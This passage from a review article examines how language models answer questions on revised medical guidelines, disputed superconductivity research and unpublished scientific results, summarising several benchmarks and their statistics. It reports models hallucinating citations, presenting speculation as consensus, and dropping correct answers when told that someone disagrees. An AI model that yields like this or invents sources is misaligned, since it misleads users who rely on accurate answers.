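A stronger test would use Olmo 3 7B, one of the models tested, because its training corpus is public. Researchers could count the documents that give the old and new versions of each recommendation, then compare guidelines from the same year that differ in coverage. If coverage matters, Olmo should do better on the guidelines with more of it. If coverage explains the whole decline, guidelines with equal coverage should get similar scores regardless of year.

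*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) avoids the difficulty of counting documents by using sets of models that share a design and training method but are trained on web pages collected in different years. Researchers could test such models on the TempoMed-Bench questions to find how many years after a revision the new answer replaces the old one. A delay of several years would suggest that a model needs repeated exposure to the new advice before its answer changes.

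A training experiment on general facts suggests that repetition is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained one 6-billion-parameter model on web pages from 2020 to 2024 in random order, which is standard practice, and another on pages from 2018 to 2025 in date order. They then asked multiple-choice questions such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year, with coaches from other years among the wrong options.

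The model trained on pages in random order did best on facts from around 2015 and 2020. Its accuracy fell almost to chance on facts from 2024, even though its training text included pages from that year. Fabre and colleagues suspect that older facts had an advantage because web pages repeat them year after year. The model trained in date order did much better on recent facts and worse on older ones. Its training text ran a year longer, which makes the comparison less fair. But Fabre and colleagues saved a version of this model after each year of text, and each version did best on facts from the year just before its text ended.

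The order of training documents evidently matters as well as their number, with later documents having more weight. Developers might therefore be able to reduce the lag on recent guidelines by training on them last, without waiting for more people to write about them. But the model could then lose its knowledge of older versions, which doctors still need when they interpret past treatment decisions.

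### Adding search tools

Guan and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 access to two systems that can look up information. ToolUniverse is a collection of biomedical tools, including some that search medical papers and drug data, and Biomni is an AI agent for biomedical research. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Tools | Current guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
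| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

The changes range from a loss of 3.15 points to a gain of 14.14. With 721 questions, differences of one to three points could easily be due to chance, so the tools made little or no clear difference for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 gained most on older guidelines, where its stored knowledge was weakest, but even with ToolUniverse it got almost half of those questions wrong.

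Guan and colleagues attribute the limited gains mainly to conflicts between sources. Medical searches are especially likely to return documents that give different advice, because a society's successive guidelines have similar titles and vocabulary. A model can therefore find the right guideline and still base its answer on another one.

One example is a question about follow-up after drug treatment for a gastrointestinal stromal tumor, a rare cancer of the digestive tract. The correct source was a 2022 guideline from two Spanish medical groups. The model's first search returned nothing. A web search then found that guideline, along with links to others from 2016, 2017, 2021 and 2023 on the same or related tumors. Another search found a general review of stomach tumors, and the model answered the question incorrectly.

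Conflicting sources may have contributed, but the printed search record suggests a simpler explanation, that the model found the right guideline without reading the part that contained the answer. It retrieved the abstract, which describes the disease and recommends treatment by specialist teams but gives no follow-up schedule. The search results contained only short extracts, and nothing in the record shows the model opening the full text.

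Vladika and colleagues also tested simple retrieval on MedChangeQA by giving five models the abstract of the first PubMed result for each question. F1 scores against the latest labels rose by 3 to 16 points, but the best was still 42. Some models may have answered from a single study or from a conclusion that Cochrane had already replaced, because the first result was not necessarily the latest Cochrane review, or even a systematic review.

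## Questions experts still dispute: high-temperature superconductivity

When a medical society revises its advice, it settles which answer is current. In other fields, specialists can write about a question for years without settling it, as they have with the value of the Hubble constant.

A superconductor conducts electricity with no resistance below a certain temperature. In ordinary superconductors such as lead, vibrations in the crystal help electrons form pairs, and physicists have had a theory of this since 1957. In 1986 researchers discovered superconductivity at much higher temperatures in cuprates, which are compounds of copper, oxygen and other elements. The record for a cuprate is about −140 °C, higher than the 1957 theory can explain. Physicists have since measured the cuprates in great detail, but still do not agree on what makes their electrons pair.

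In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) used the cuprates to test whether chatbots and similar systems understand a field as its experts do. The literature is large but finite, so a panel could identify the important experiments. Much of the panel's expertise was in knowing how those experiments fit together, which early conclusions turned out to be wrong, and why physicists gave up once-promising ideas.

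### The panel's test

Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions and the answers they expected. Some questions had widely accepted answers, while others involved conflicting measurements or rival interpretations. The specialists also recommended 15 review articles. The team collected the papers cited in these reviews and added 28 recent experimental papers, for a total of 3,279. A language model then classified the papers using their titles and abstracts, and the 1,726 it labeled experimental became the curated collection.

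Six systems answered the questions in December 2024. ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro could search the web. NotebookLM and a system the team built worked from the curated collection. NotebookLM is a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies. The team's system found passages similar to the question, had the small model Gemini 1.5 Flash write an answer from them, and added figures from the papers. Newer models have since replaced all the models named here.

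Nine experts graded the written answers without being told which system wrote them. They gave each answer 0 for bad, 1 for OK or 2 for good on each of four criteria: balance between viewpoints, factual comprehensiveness, succinctness and supporting evidence. Two experts also graded the images from the two systems that regularly supplied them. The team kept a grade only if the same expert had graded all six systems on that question and criterion, so a strict grader could not put one system at a disadvantage.

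Guo and colleagues do not report how closely the graders agreed, although grades for balance may depend on which theory an expert favors.

### A single number and a body of evidence

One question was at what doping level the Lifshitz transition occurs in LSCO, a cuprate made of lanthanum, strontium, copper and oxygen. Doping LSCO means replacing some of the lanthanum with strontium, which changes the number of mobile charges. At the Lifshitz transition, the charges stop behaving like positive "holes" (missing electrons) and start behaving like electrons. All six systems answered satisfactorily with a definite number, and the two that used the curated collection gave more detail and context.

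Another question was what evidence there is that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a doping level at which the material would change phase at absolute zero. Many physicists think such a point could explain the cuprates' strange behavior at higher temperatures, but they disagree about what kind of order disappears there and whether it has anything to do with superconductivity.

The panel expected a full answer to include ten lines of evidence:

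- electrons that behave as if their mass grew without limit
- a peak in the heat capacity at low temperature
- a peak in the Hall number, a measure of how many charges carry the current
- a jump in the density of charge carriers
- responses that depend only on the ratio of frequency to temperature
- a change from partial to complete Fermi surfaces, which mark the boundary between filled and empty electron states
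- X-ray measurements of how far ordered patterns extend
- kinks in ultrasound measurements
- electrical resistance that stays proportional to temperature down to very low temperatures
- a large voltage in response to a temperature difference

Even the best answers covered only a few pieces of the evidence. NotebookLM and the custom system both described the heat capacity peak and the resistance, and mentioned changes in the Hall effect without the detail the panel wanted. Both also said the subject was unsettled. A student could easily mistake either answer for a good summary, because nothing in it indicates that most of the evidence is missing.

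The two questions differ in breadth as well as in how far experts agree, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of disagreement. The first can be answered with one number, while the second requires a survey of experiments by different methods, and a survey of a settled subject might have been just as incomplete. The prompt also included an instruction to answer concisely, which discourages a list of ten items. Guo and colleagues could have separated these effects by reporting scores for agreed and disputed questions of similar breadth, but they give only overall results.

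### Matching words, outdated evidence and speculation

Some of the missing experiments were in the curated collection, but the papers reporting them did not use the words "quantum critical point". A physicist knows that a peak in heat capacity is relevant to the question even without that term, but a system that retrieves passages by their similarity to the question can miss such a paper. Tools that search in several steps might do better, but the panel did not grade any.

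NotebookLM's answer about electron pairing had a different problem. It presented an old conclusion and its correction as competing views. In s-wave pairing, the simplest pattern, the pairing has the same sign in every direction. In d-wave pairing, it changes sign with direction and vanishes along certain lines. NotebookLM correctly said that the evidence strongly favors d-wave pairing in cuprates. But for electron-doped cuprates, in which doping adds electrons, it listed s-wave pairing as one view alongside evidence of d-wave pairing in some of these materials. Early experiments had suggested s-wave pairing, but later papers in the same collection had revised that conclusion.

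This kind of error is harder to prevent than outdated clinical advice, because no physics society announces when researchers have stopped believing an interpretation. A reader has to infer this from later papers, which may not mention the earlier ones. Instructing a chatbot to present several viewpoints can make the error more likely, because the answer may include a view that the field has dropped. The panel found that NotebookLM occasionally went too far in balancing viewpoints.

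The same answer contained a clear hallucination. It cited neutron scattering as evidence about the pairing pattern, but neutron scattering does not measure that pattern, and none of the cited papers mentioned the technique. Two of the references were about materials other than cuprates.

The panel also found that the systems presented speculation as consensus. The four that searched the web often cited popular articles or preprints that had not been peer reviewed, and sometimes repeated a theorist's interpretation of an experiment without saying that it was speculative. The confident tone of the answers made these errors harder for non-experts to notice. Guo and colleagues presume that unvetted text in the training data caused the problem. That is probably part of the explanation, but peer review would not remove the problem, because a journal can publish a careful argument for a theory that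 few physicists accept, and a model cannot learn from that text alone how few accept it.

Some evidence was out of reach because it was in figures. When asked how large the vortices in these superconductors are, a system should ideally have found an image showing them as bright patches about 100 ångströms (10 nanometres) across, but neither system that supplied images found it. The custom system chose figures mainly by their captions and could not take measurements from the images, so it relied on the papers' written descriptions of their data.

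### Curated papers and the open web

NotebookLM did best overall. Guo and colleagues graph the mean scores without printing the values, but they list p-values for the comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. In each cell of the table, the first p-value is for NotebookLM against a web system, and the second is for the custom system against the same web system.

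| Web system | Balance | Comprehensiveness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | <0.001, 0.07 | <0.001, 0.61 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Perplexity | <0.001, 0.01 | <0.001, 0.62 | 0.04, 0.005 |
| Claude | <0.001, 0.003 | <0.001, 0.21 | <0.001, 0.002 |
| Gemini | <0.001, 0.54 | 0.03, 0.14 | 0.01, 0.03 |

NotebookLM's lead over every web system is unlikely to be due to chance. The custom system had the same papers as NotebookLM, but on comprehensiveness it was not clearly different from any of the four web systems. On evidence, NotebookLM's lead over the custom system (p = 0.0000002) was much clearer than its lead over ChatGPT, Perplexity or Gemini, so the custom system seems to have scored below all three. The paper's conclusion that curated collections generally produce better answers is therefore based mostly on NotebookLM's results.

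NotebookLM had advantages besides its vetted sources. *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), a Google Research article about the study, states that 765 of the experimental papers were open access. The other 961 came from publishers, so the web systems may not have been able to read them in full. The team also told NotebookLM to write for readers with a doctorate in physics, to prefer experiments to theories and to summarize the major points of view. These instructions closely match the grading criteria, and the paper describes no similar instructions for the web systems. The request to summarize the major points of view may explain some of NotebookLM's lead in balance.

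Another reason for caution is that Google makes NotebookLM, and 11 of the paper's 23 authors list Google as an affiliation. Blind grading guards against favoritism, but NotebookLM's answers had a distinctive layout, with numbered "perspectives" followed by an analysis of how they relate, and a grader who knew the product might have recognized it. The two accounts also disagree about succinctness. The paper rates NotebookLM slightly better, while Venugopalan and Kim call it the least succinct of the six. The long answers in the supplement make the second description more believable.

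### Measuring consensus across thousands of papers

In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (June 2026), Cheng, He and colleagues gave models a narrower task in the same field. They started with 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine proposed mechanisms of superconductivity. Guided by about 25 expert-made examples, GPT-5 mini then read the abstracts and scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 to 5. Of the nearly 18,000 papers, 5,446 supported at least one mechanism.

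The totals look sensible. Pairing through crystal vibrations dominated the early literature, and after the discovery of the cuprates, support spread across several mechanisms, especially magnetic fluctuations. The mix of mechanisms also differed between families of superconductors, so the model was not assigning the same default explanation to every paper.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 50 random papers by varying the model and the wording of the prompt and abstracts. The overall pattern of scores persisted, and the largest disagreements were between models. But only about 30% of the papers in the full set supported any mechanism, so the sample probably contained about 15 that did. Agreement that the rest should score zero is little evidence that the method scores disputed claims reliably. The checks also did not test whether physicists would have given the same scores.

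Judging what the field believes requires a further decision about how much each paper should count. In one analysis, Cheng and colleagues multiplied a paper's score by its citations and by a factor that favors newer research techniques:

weight of a technique = e^(−0.05 × age in years)

In 2026, a technique from 1986 gets a weight of e⁻², or 0.14, and one from 2006 gets e⁻¹, or 0.37. With equal citations and scores, a paper using the newer technique counts 2.7 times as much. The weighting increased support for charge patterns as a mechanism in cuprates. It also reduced support for crystal vibrations in single-element superconductors, where that explanation is textbook physics. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the weighting reveals emerging reinterpretations, but it could equally be distorting the result.

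The study shows that a model can classify the opinion stated in each abstract and that software can then count the results. A chatbot answering a question has no such tally to consult. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully separate the papers' findings from their authors' interpretations, and that it cannot determine which mechanism is correct.

Interpretations are harder to check than numbers. In *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*, Lu (2026) used a model to extract the properties of superconductors from 26,184 papers, then used software to reject values that did not appear in the text. Another model audited 500 of the remaining records and confirmed that, for 93.4% of them, the paper stated the value and the text was about the right compound. The software could not check pairing symmetry and mechanism directly in this way, because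 papers report them in words.

Even a correctly copied number can mislead. An earlier version of the database listed iron selenide's transition temperature as 109 kelvins, which a paper had reported for a single layer of the material on a special surface. Bulk iron selenide becomes superconducting at about 8 kelvins.

### Newer models

Models have become much better at physics problems with one definite answer. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025), which shares two senior authors with the cuprate study, contains 50 research-level problems in condensed matter theory, the field that includes superconductivity. GPT-5 solved 30% of them, and 17 models averaged 11.4%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.0% on the original problems and 87.2% after physicists repaired 29 of them and dropped one.

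Ansari and colleagues used a different grading method, so the 30% and 61% are not strictly comparable. These results also don't show how well newer models survey a disputed literature. Some members of the cuprate panel noticed that newer models handled text better, but Guo and colleagues did not grade these models, and say that expert grading takes too much work to repeat for each release.

The closest recent evidence comes from medicine and biology. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 3,602 questions, each with two to four research abstracts. The strongest models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, usually had pass rates of 85 to 95% when the abstracts agreed, when differences in study conditions explained the conflict, or when the abstracts did not answer the question.

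The models did far worse when the studies really conflicted. In one example, some experiments on rats found that the hormone ANP stimulates the release of renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure, while others found that ANP inhibits it. Reviewers judged inhibition to be better supported. Across the 780 such questions, the models matched the reviewers' choice only 4 to 34% of the time, even with a prompt stating that the evidence conflicted and instructing them to commit to one conclusion. In 69% of the failures that Zhang, Ma and colleagues analyzed, the model did not commit to a conclusion.

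The cuprate panel might have given some of those answers a good grade for balance. A physicist who asks what causes superconductivity in cuprates should hear about several theories, but a doctor may need to know which of two conflicting trials was better designed. The 2024 systems sometimes sounded too certain, while the 2026 models often didn't favor either side even when reviewers thought the evidence did. In both cases the confidence of the answers didn't match the evidence, but more caution would correct only the 2024 systems' error.

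A user can also cause errors just by telling a chatbot that someone disagrees with it. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave five older models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, along with the relevant evidence. They then told each model that another assistant specializing in the subject disagreed, but not why. Accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

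Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, h the share of correct answers that the model then changes, and b the share of wrong answers that it changes. Reconsidering improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes:

(1 − a) × b > a × h

If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, then changes 10% of its correct answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, it loses 90 correct answers and gains 20. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 83%. To break even, it would have to correct wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones. In a smaller test of four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid losing accuracy. In a field like cuprate superconductivity, a user can almost always find a real expert who disagrees with the model's answer.

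## Findings published after the model was trained

Most of the guidelines and experiments that models got wrong in medicine and superconductivity were published before developers collected the training text, so a model could have recalled them. Without search, a model cannot recall later findings and can only predict them from its training text on the subject. Recalled and predicted answers may look the same to a user, but predicting is much harder, and specialists often fail at it too.

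### Biology questions made from new abstracts

*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DBench-Bio, a biology benchmark designed for monthly updates. The team collected abstracts added to PubMed in December 2025 or January 2026 from leading journals in 12 subfields, including genetics, neuroscience and pharmacology. A language model turned each abstract's main finding into one question and a reference answer of a few short points. The team kept only the pairs that DeepSeek-V3.2 rated as fully clear, focused on the abstract's central finding and relevant to the subfield. With a cap of 500 questions per subfield each month, the benchmark had 4,231 questions for December and 3,791 for January.

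DeepSeek-V3.2 also graded the models' answers from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (entirely correct and comprehensive). A 3 means that the answer has some correct information but also significant errors or gaps. Three biologists graded a sample of answers, and a statistical test indicated that DeepSeek-V3.2 could replace them as a grader. It was also one of the models tested, but it doesn't seem to have favored itself, since OpenAI's GPT-5 series led in nearly every subfield.

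All the models, including GPT-5.2, had low average scores in both months. They did worst in mathematical and computational biology. Giving GPT-5 mini a PubMed search tool made little difference, because the team had limited the search to papers published before the test period so that the model could not find the answers. GPT-5 mini did better when it could alternate between reasoning and searching, or follow a fixed sequence of planning, searching and reviewing. Either the older papers contained some clues or the extra reasoning helped.

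Some models may have seen the answers to some questions during training. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025, and GLM-4.7 on December 23, so some of the December papers were older than the models. The models' training text probably ended months earlier, so they are unlikely to have learned many answers from the journals. Preprints are a more likely source, because biologists often post a paper online long before a journal publishes it. Learning answers from either source would raise the scores, so it cannot explain why they are low.

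### A textbook mechanism and the published one

One question was how brusatol, a compound from a medicinal plant, inhibits the progression of gastric cancer. The reference answer is a chain of events:

1. Brusatol binds to an enzyme called P4HA2 and causes the cell to break it down.
2. The cell then uses less sugar by glycolysis and makes less lactate.
3. With less lactate, the cell attaches fewer lactate-derived tags to histones, the proteins around which DNA winds.
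4. A gene called TTK, which cells need for division, becomes less active.
5. The cancer cells multiply less and the tumor grows more slowly.

The model's answer contained none of the first four steps. According to the answer, brusatol suppresses the NRF2 pathway, which protects cells from oxidative damage, and may also weaken growth signals such as PI3K/AKT, halt the cell cycle, hinder metastasis and make cancer cells more sensitive to chemotherapy. A well-read biologist might also have begun with NRF2, because brusatol was already known for inhibiting it. The other proposals would apply to many cancer drugs.

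Yang and colleagues classify this answer as a mechanism error, but the new finding does not disprove the older mechanism. Brusatol could both suppress NRF2 and trigger the breakdown of P4HA2. The model reasonably summarized what biologists would have expected but failed to predict what one group then observed. The answer would have been useless to a user who asked the same question to learn about the new paper, and the user could not have told from it that a more specific result existed.

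The reference answers can also be too narrow. When asked how melatonin reduces inflammation in astrocytes, a type of brain cell, a model mentioned that melatonin inhibits NF-kappaB and increases SIRT1 activity. The reference answer includes both molecules, along with changes in several others that the experimenters happened to measure. Yang and colleagues cite the model's answer as an example of replacing the specific findings with generic mechanisms.

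Another question was about the key mechanisms by which cancer cells themselves help tumors evade the immune system. Biologists have written about this for decades, and no single recent experiment could supply the answer. The model listed five mechanisms and the reference answer listed four. Both lists included impaired antigen presentation, which makes cancer cells less visible to immune cells, and PD-L1, a protein that restrains immune cells. The judge presumably took off marks for the mechanisms that didn't match, although either list might have appeared in a textbook. Some of the low scores therefore reflect which of several acceptable answers the reference gave.

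### Why the two biology scores are not comparable

Yang and colleagues also gave the models the biology questions from MMLU-Pro. All the reasoning models scored above 90%, and the team interprets the contrast with their DBench-Bio scores as a gap between memorizing knowledge and discovering it.

The size of that gap is unknown because the two benchmarks' scores are on different scales. An MMLU-Pro score is the percentage of ten-option questions that a model answered correctly. A DBench-Bio score is an average grade for free-form answers, and the lowest grade is 1, so an average of 3 would not mean 60% correct. A model would probably also lose marks for omissions if it had to write its own answers to the MMLU-Pro questions.

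A fairer comparison would use the same kind of question and the same judge on older abstracts, such as those from 2015. If models scored much higher on the older findings, the difference would measure how much it helps to have had a chance to learn the result. If they scored almost as low, the format or the obscurity of the findings would explain the low scores.

Rankings are easier to interpret because they don't require a common scale. Baichuan-M2, a medical model, came last on both tests. Gemini 3 Flash led on MMLU-Pro but did relatively poorly on DBench-Bio. Basic knowledge of biology therefore seems to help with the new questions, but it doesn't determine which of the strong models does best.

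The team concludes that models need better reasoning to discover knowledge. That may be true of some questions, but only an experiment could establish that brusatol binds to P4HA2 in a cell, or which metal ion to choose in the phthalocyanine task.

### Choosing between a real result and an altered one

In an earlier test, models did far better than specialists. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023. For each one, a neuroscientist wrote a second version that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by changing a decrease to an increase or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The models and specialists had to pick the real abstract from each pair.

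The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Experts who rated themselves in the top fifth for knowledge of the topic scored 66.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so the averages corrected for guessing are 63% for the models and 27% for the neuroscientists. Even Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, small open models that their developers have long since replaced, beat the experts.

Luo and colleagues did not ask the models which abstract was real. They calculated each model's perplexity for both versions, which measures how surprising a text is to the model:

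perplexity = e^(average of −log P over all tokens)

As before, P is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. If the average penalty is 2.00 for one version and 2.05 for the other, the perplexities are 7.39 and 7.77, and the first version counts as the model's choice because it has the lower perplexity. The gap between the two perplexities also served as a measure of confidence, and the models were more often right when the gap was large.

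This method limits how far the result applies to chatbots. Most users of a commercial chatbot cannot see its perplexity for a text and have to rely on what it writes. Versions of the models tuned for conversation did slightly worse than the untuned versions, even with the same scoring. Luo and colleagues warn that asking a model in words may give less reliable judgments.

Memorization probably did not produce the high scores. The models did no better on abstracts from January 2023 than on those from October, although the earlier ones were more likely to be in the training text. The team also checked for a sign of memorization: text that a model predicts easily even though compression software cannot shrink it much. Unlike the Gettysburg Address, the abstracts did not show this sign. This check is weak on its own, because it hardly distinguished scientific articles that were in some models'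 training text from those that were not. A small model that the researchers trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without the test abstracts, also beat the experts, which is better evidence against memorization.

It is less clear what the models had learned. They did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the altered results, so they must have been using the background and methods. They may have known which results such an experiment tends to produce. But they may also have picked up hints from the way the abstract introduced the problem, because scientists write abstracts after they know the outcome. The neuroscientists saw the same hints and may have made less use of them.

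The models may not reach their answers the way a scientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on the same test. The abstracts that were difficult for models also tended to differ from those that were difficult for experts. The correlation in difficulty was 0.15 on average between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

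*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* uses another 100 abstracts, altered by GPT-4, and answers from the same group of neuroscientists. The models still clearly outperformed the neuroscientists, but by a smaller margin. This makes it less likely that the result depends on how the human editors altered the text, but it is not an independent replication.

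### Later tests of prediction

A larger test in other sciences produced much lower scores. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 405 tasks in physics, chemistry and biology, based on experiments published after March 2025. Each task describes the experimental setup and the measurements, and the model has to predict the outcome by choosing among three or four options, writing a free answer or giving a number. The 15 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could not search.

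The models got between 14 and 26% of the tasks right, and specialists working in their own subfields got about 20%. About 40% of the tasks were multiple choice, so if each had one correct option, guessing on those alone would have scored 10 to 13% overall. The weakest models did little better than that. Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on free-form answers and lowest on numerical answers.

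These experts seem to have been no better at prediction than Luo's neuroscientists, but they knew which of their answers to trust. Their accuracy was about 5% on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered very predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whether or not they called an outcome predictable. The models did better on tasks the experts had rated as more predictable, so some outcomes were easier for them, but their own ratings did not reflect this.

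Giving the models relevant facts that experts had selected from earlier papers raised their accuracy by about three points on average. When the models wrote their own background notes first, accuracy usually fell. Sehwag and colleagues quizzed each model on the experts' facts and found that it already knew more than 70% of them. Most models still predicted better when the prompt included the facts they knew. This suggests that the models did not always use relevant facts they had learned, just as GPT-5 failed to recall Wikipedia facts it had stored.

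*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on models' answers to multiple-choice questions drawn from abstracts, such as which approach is most likely to achieve a given result by March 2026.

Newer models have done better in machine learning, a field that suits them. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to programs that solve standard machine learning tasks, such as recognizing dog breeds or toxic comments. They asked for changes that would worsen the results as well as changes that would improve them, then ran the experiments. In one experiment, adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions reduced a measure of error from 0.432 to 0.361. Nobody had published these outcomes,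 so no model could have recalled them.

Five models then predicted the new score for each change. The table covers the 269 changes that gave usable results in October 2026. R² measures how closely the predictions follow the actual changes, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect straight line). The slope shows the size of the predicted changes relative to the actual ones. Ideally, it is 1.

| Model | Direction correct | R² | Slope |
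|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

All five models could usually tell whether a change would help or harm, but they underestimated how much. Their accuracy also varied by task, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching an R² of 0.94 for toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. More reasoning helped the three strongest models, and raised the R² of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49. Machine learning is a favorable case because programmers have written a great deal about its techniques, and most of the proposed changes were variations on familiar techniques.

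Survey research also seems fairly predictable. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects and were at least as good as those of human forecasters. GPT-4 could therefore tell which effects would be larger, but the sizes it predicted could still be wrong. According to Bansal and colleagues, models tend to overestimate effects in social science, the opposite of the error they found in their own experiments.

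These results are compatible with the low scores on DBench-Bio. A question about whether something increases or decreases has two main answers, and general knowledge of the field often favors one. To answer the brusatol question, a model had to pick one enzyme from the roughly 20,000 proteins that human genes encode, then name several further steps. A chatbot may therefore be fairly good at guessing the direction of a new result but unable to say what the researchers found.

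### True-or-false questions about published hypotheses

Two-option questions can also make a model look better than it is. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals was true or false. They asked each question ten times and counted an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. According to *AI gets a D*, a Washington State University news release, these were the free versions, and Cicek found comparable results with other AI tools.

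| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy on hypotheses the research did not support | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Hypotheses answered correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses answered incorrectly all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with mixed answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so GPT-5 mini covered 30 of the 50 points between chance and a perfect score:

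(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives 53%.

Even 60% is too generous, because random guessing is a poor standard of comparison here. The low accuracy on unsupported hypotheses means that the model almost always answered "true", and most of the hypotheses were in fact supported. Let s be the share that the research supported and a the model's accuracy on them. Then:

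0.80 = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.164

Since a cannot be more than 1, s must be at least 0.76. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%. GPT-5 mini scored at most four points higher, which is about a sixth of the gap between that program's score and a perfect score. GPT-3.5 scored, at best, barely higher than the program.

Cicek and colleagues interpret the pattern as a strong tendency to agree with whatever the user states. The models may instead have learned that most published hypotheses are supported. Journals tend to prefer positive results, and researchers sometimes leave out hypotheses that failed, so "true" is a sensible guess when a model has no other information. Researchers could separate the two explanations by also asking about the opposite of each hypothesis. A model that tends to agree with the user would call both versions true, while a model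 that had learned the publication pattern should reject most of the opposites.

Accuracy also varied with the type of hypothesis. Averaged over the two years, the models were right 9.3 times out of ten on mediation hypotheses, in which one thing affects another through a third, 8.2 times on simple effects, and 7.4 times on moderation hypotheses, in which the strength of an effect depends on circumstances. The team attributes the differences to weak conditional reasoning. But a model that nearly always answers "true" will also score highest on whichever type the research most often supports, so the differences may be weak evidence about reasoning.

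Cicek and colleagues stress that more than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer in 2025. About half of these got the same wrong answer every time, and the rest, 13.2% of all hypotheses, got mixed answers. The researchers advise managers to ask important questions several times. Repeating a question would expose mixed answers but not consistent errors, which were slightly more common in 2025 and which a user would be more likely to believe.

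It is also unclear how far this tested prediction rather than recall. The articles date from 2021 onward and were free to read online, so some were probably in the models' training text, especially GPT-5 mini's. If GPT-5 mini had learned many of the results, it should have identified far more of the unsupported hypotheses than GPT-3.5 did. The gain of less than three points suggests that it recalled few of the results, as one would expect for findings that appear in only one or two papers.

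Giving a model less and less information about a study can help show whether it is recalling the result rather than reading or predicting it. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* describes such a test, in which GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Claude classified cancer trials. Their accuracy was about 96% with the title and abstract, 79 to 88% with the title alone, and 63 to 67% with only the paper's DOI, a permanent identification code. A title can help a model recall a trial or predict its result, but a DOI doesn't describe the trial, so a correct answer has to come from recall, luck or clues such as the journal, which the code often identifies.

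### Updating a model with new papers

Developers can also add new findings to a model after its original training. *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) introduced a way to measure how well this works, using three groups of papers. "Prior" papers came out at least three months before the model's knowledge cutoff. "New" papers cite the prior ones and came out at least three months after the cutoff. "Future" papers came out later still, and the model does not receive them. For example, a prior paper might cover the basic biology of microglia, the brain's immune cells, a new paper might describe more of their features, and a future paper might report their role in Alzheimer's disease.

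The researchers assembled 5,148 such sets of three papers in ten fields. GPT-4o wrote two claims about each paper, one that the paper supports and one that it does not. The models had to judge such claims and write supported claims of their own. The researchers sorted the results into correct, incorrect and unknown, with "unknown" meaning that the model was not confident, even if its answer was right. They then updated the models with the abstracts of the new papers, either by training them further or by putting the relevant abstract in the prompt, and tested them again.

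Three measures compare the results before and after the update:

- Preservation is the share of prior claims that were correct before the update and stayed correct.
- Acquisition is the share of new claims that were unknown before the update and became correct.
- Projection is the share of future claims that were unknown before the update and became correct.

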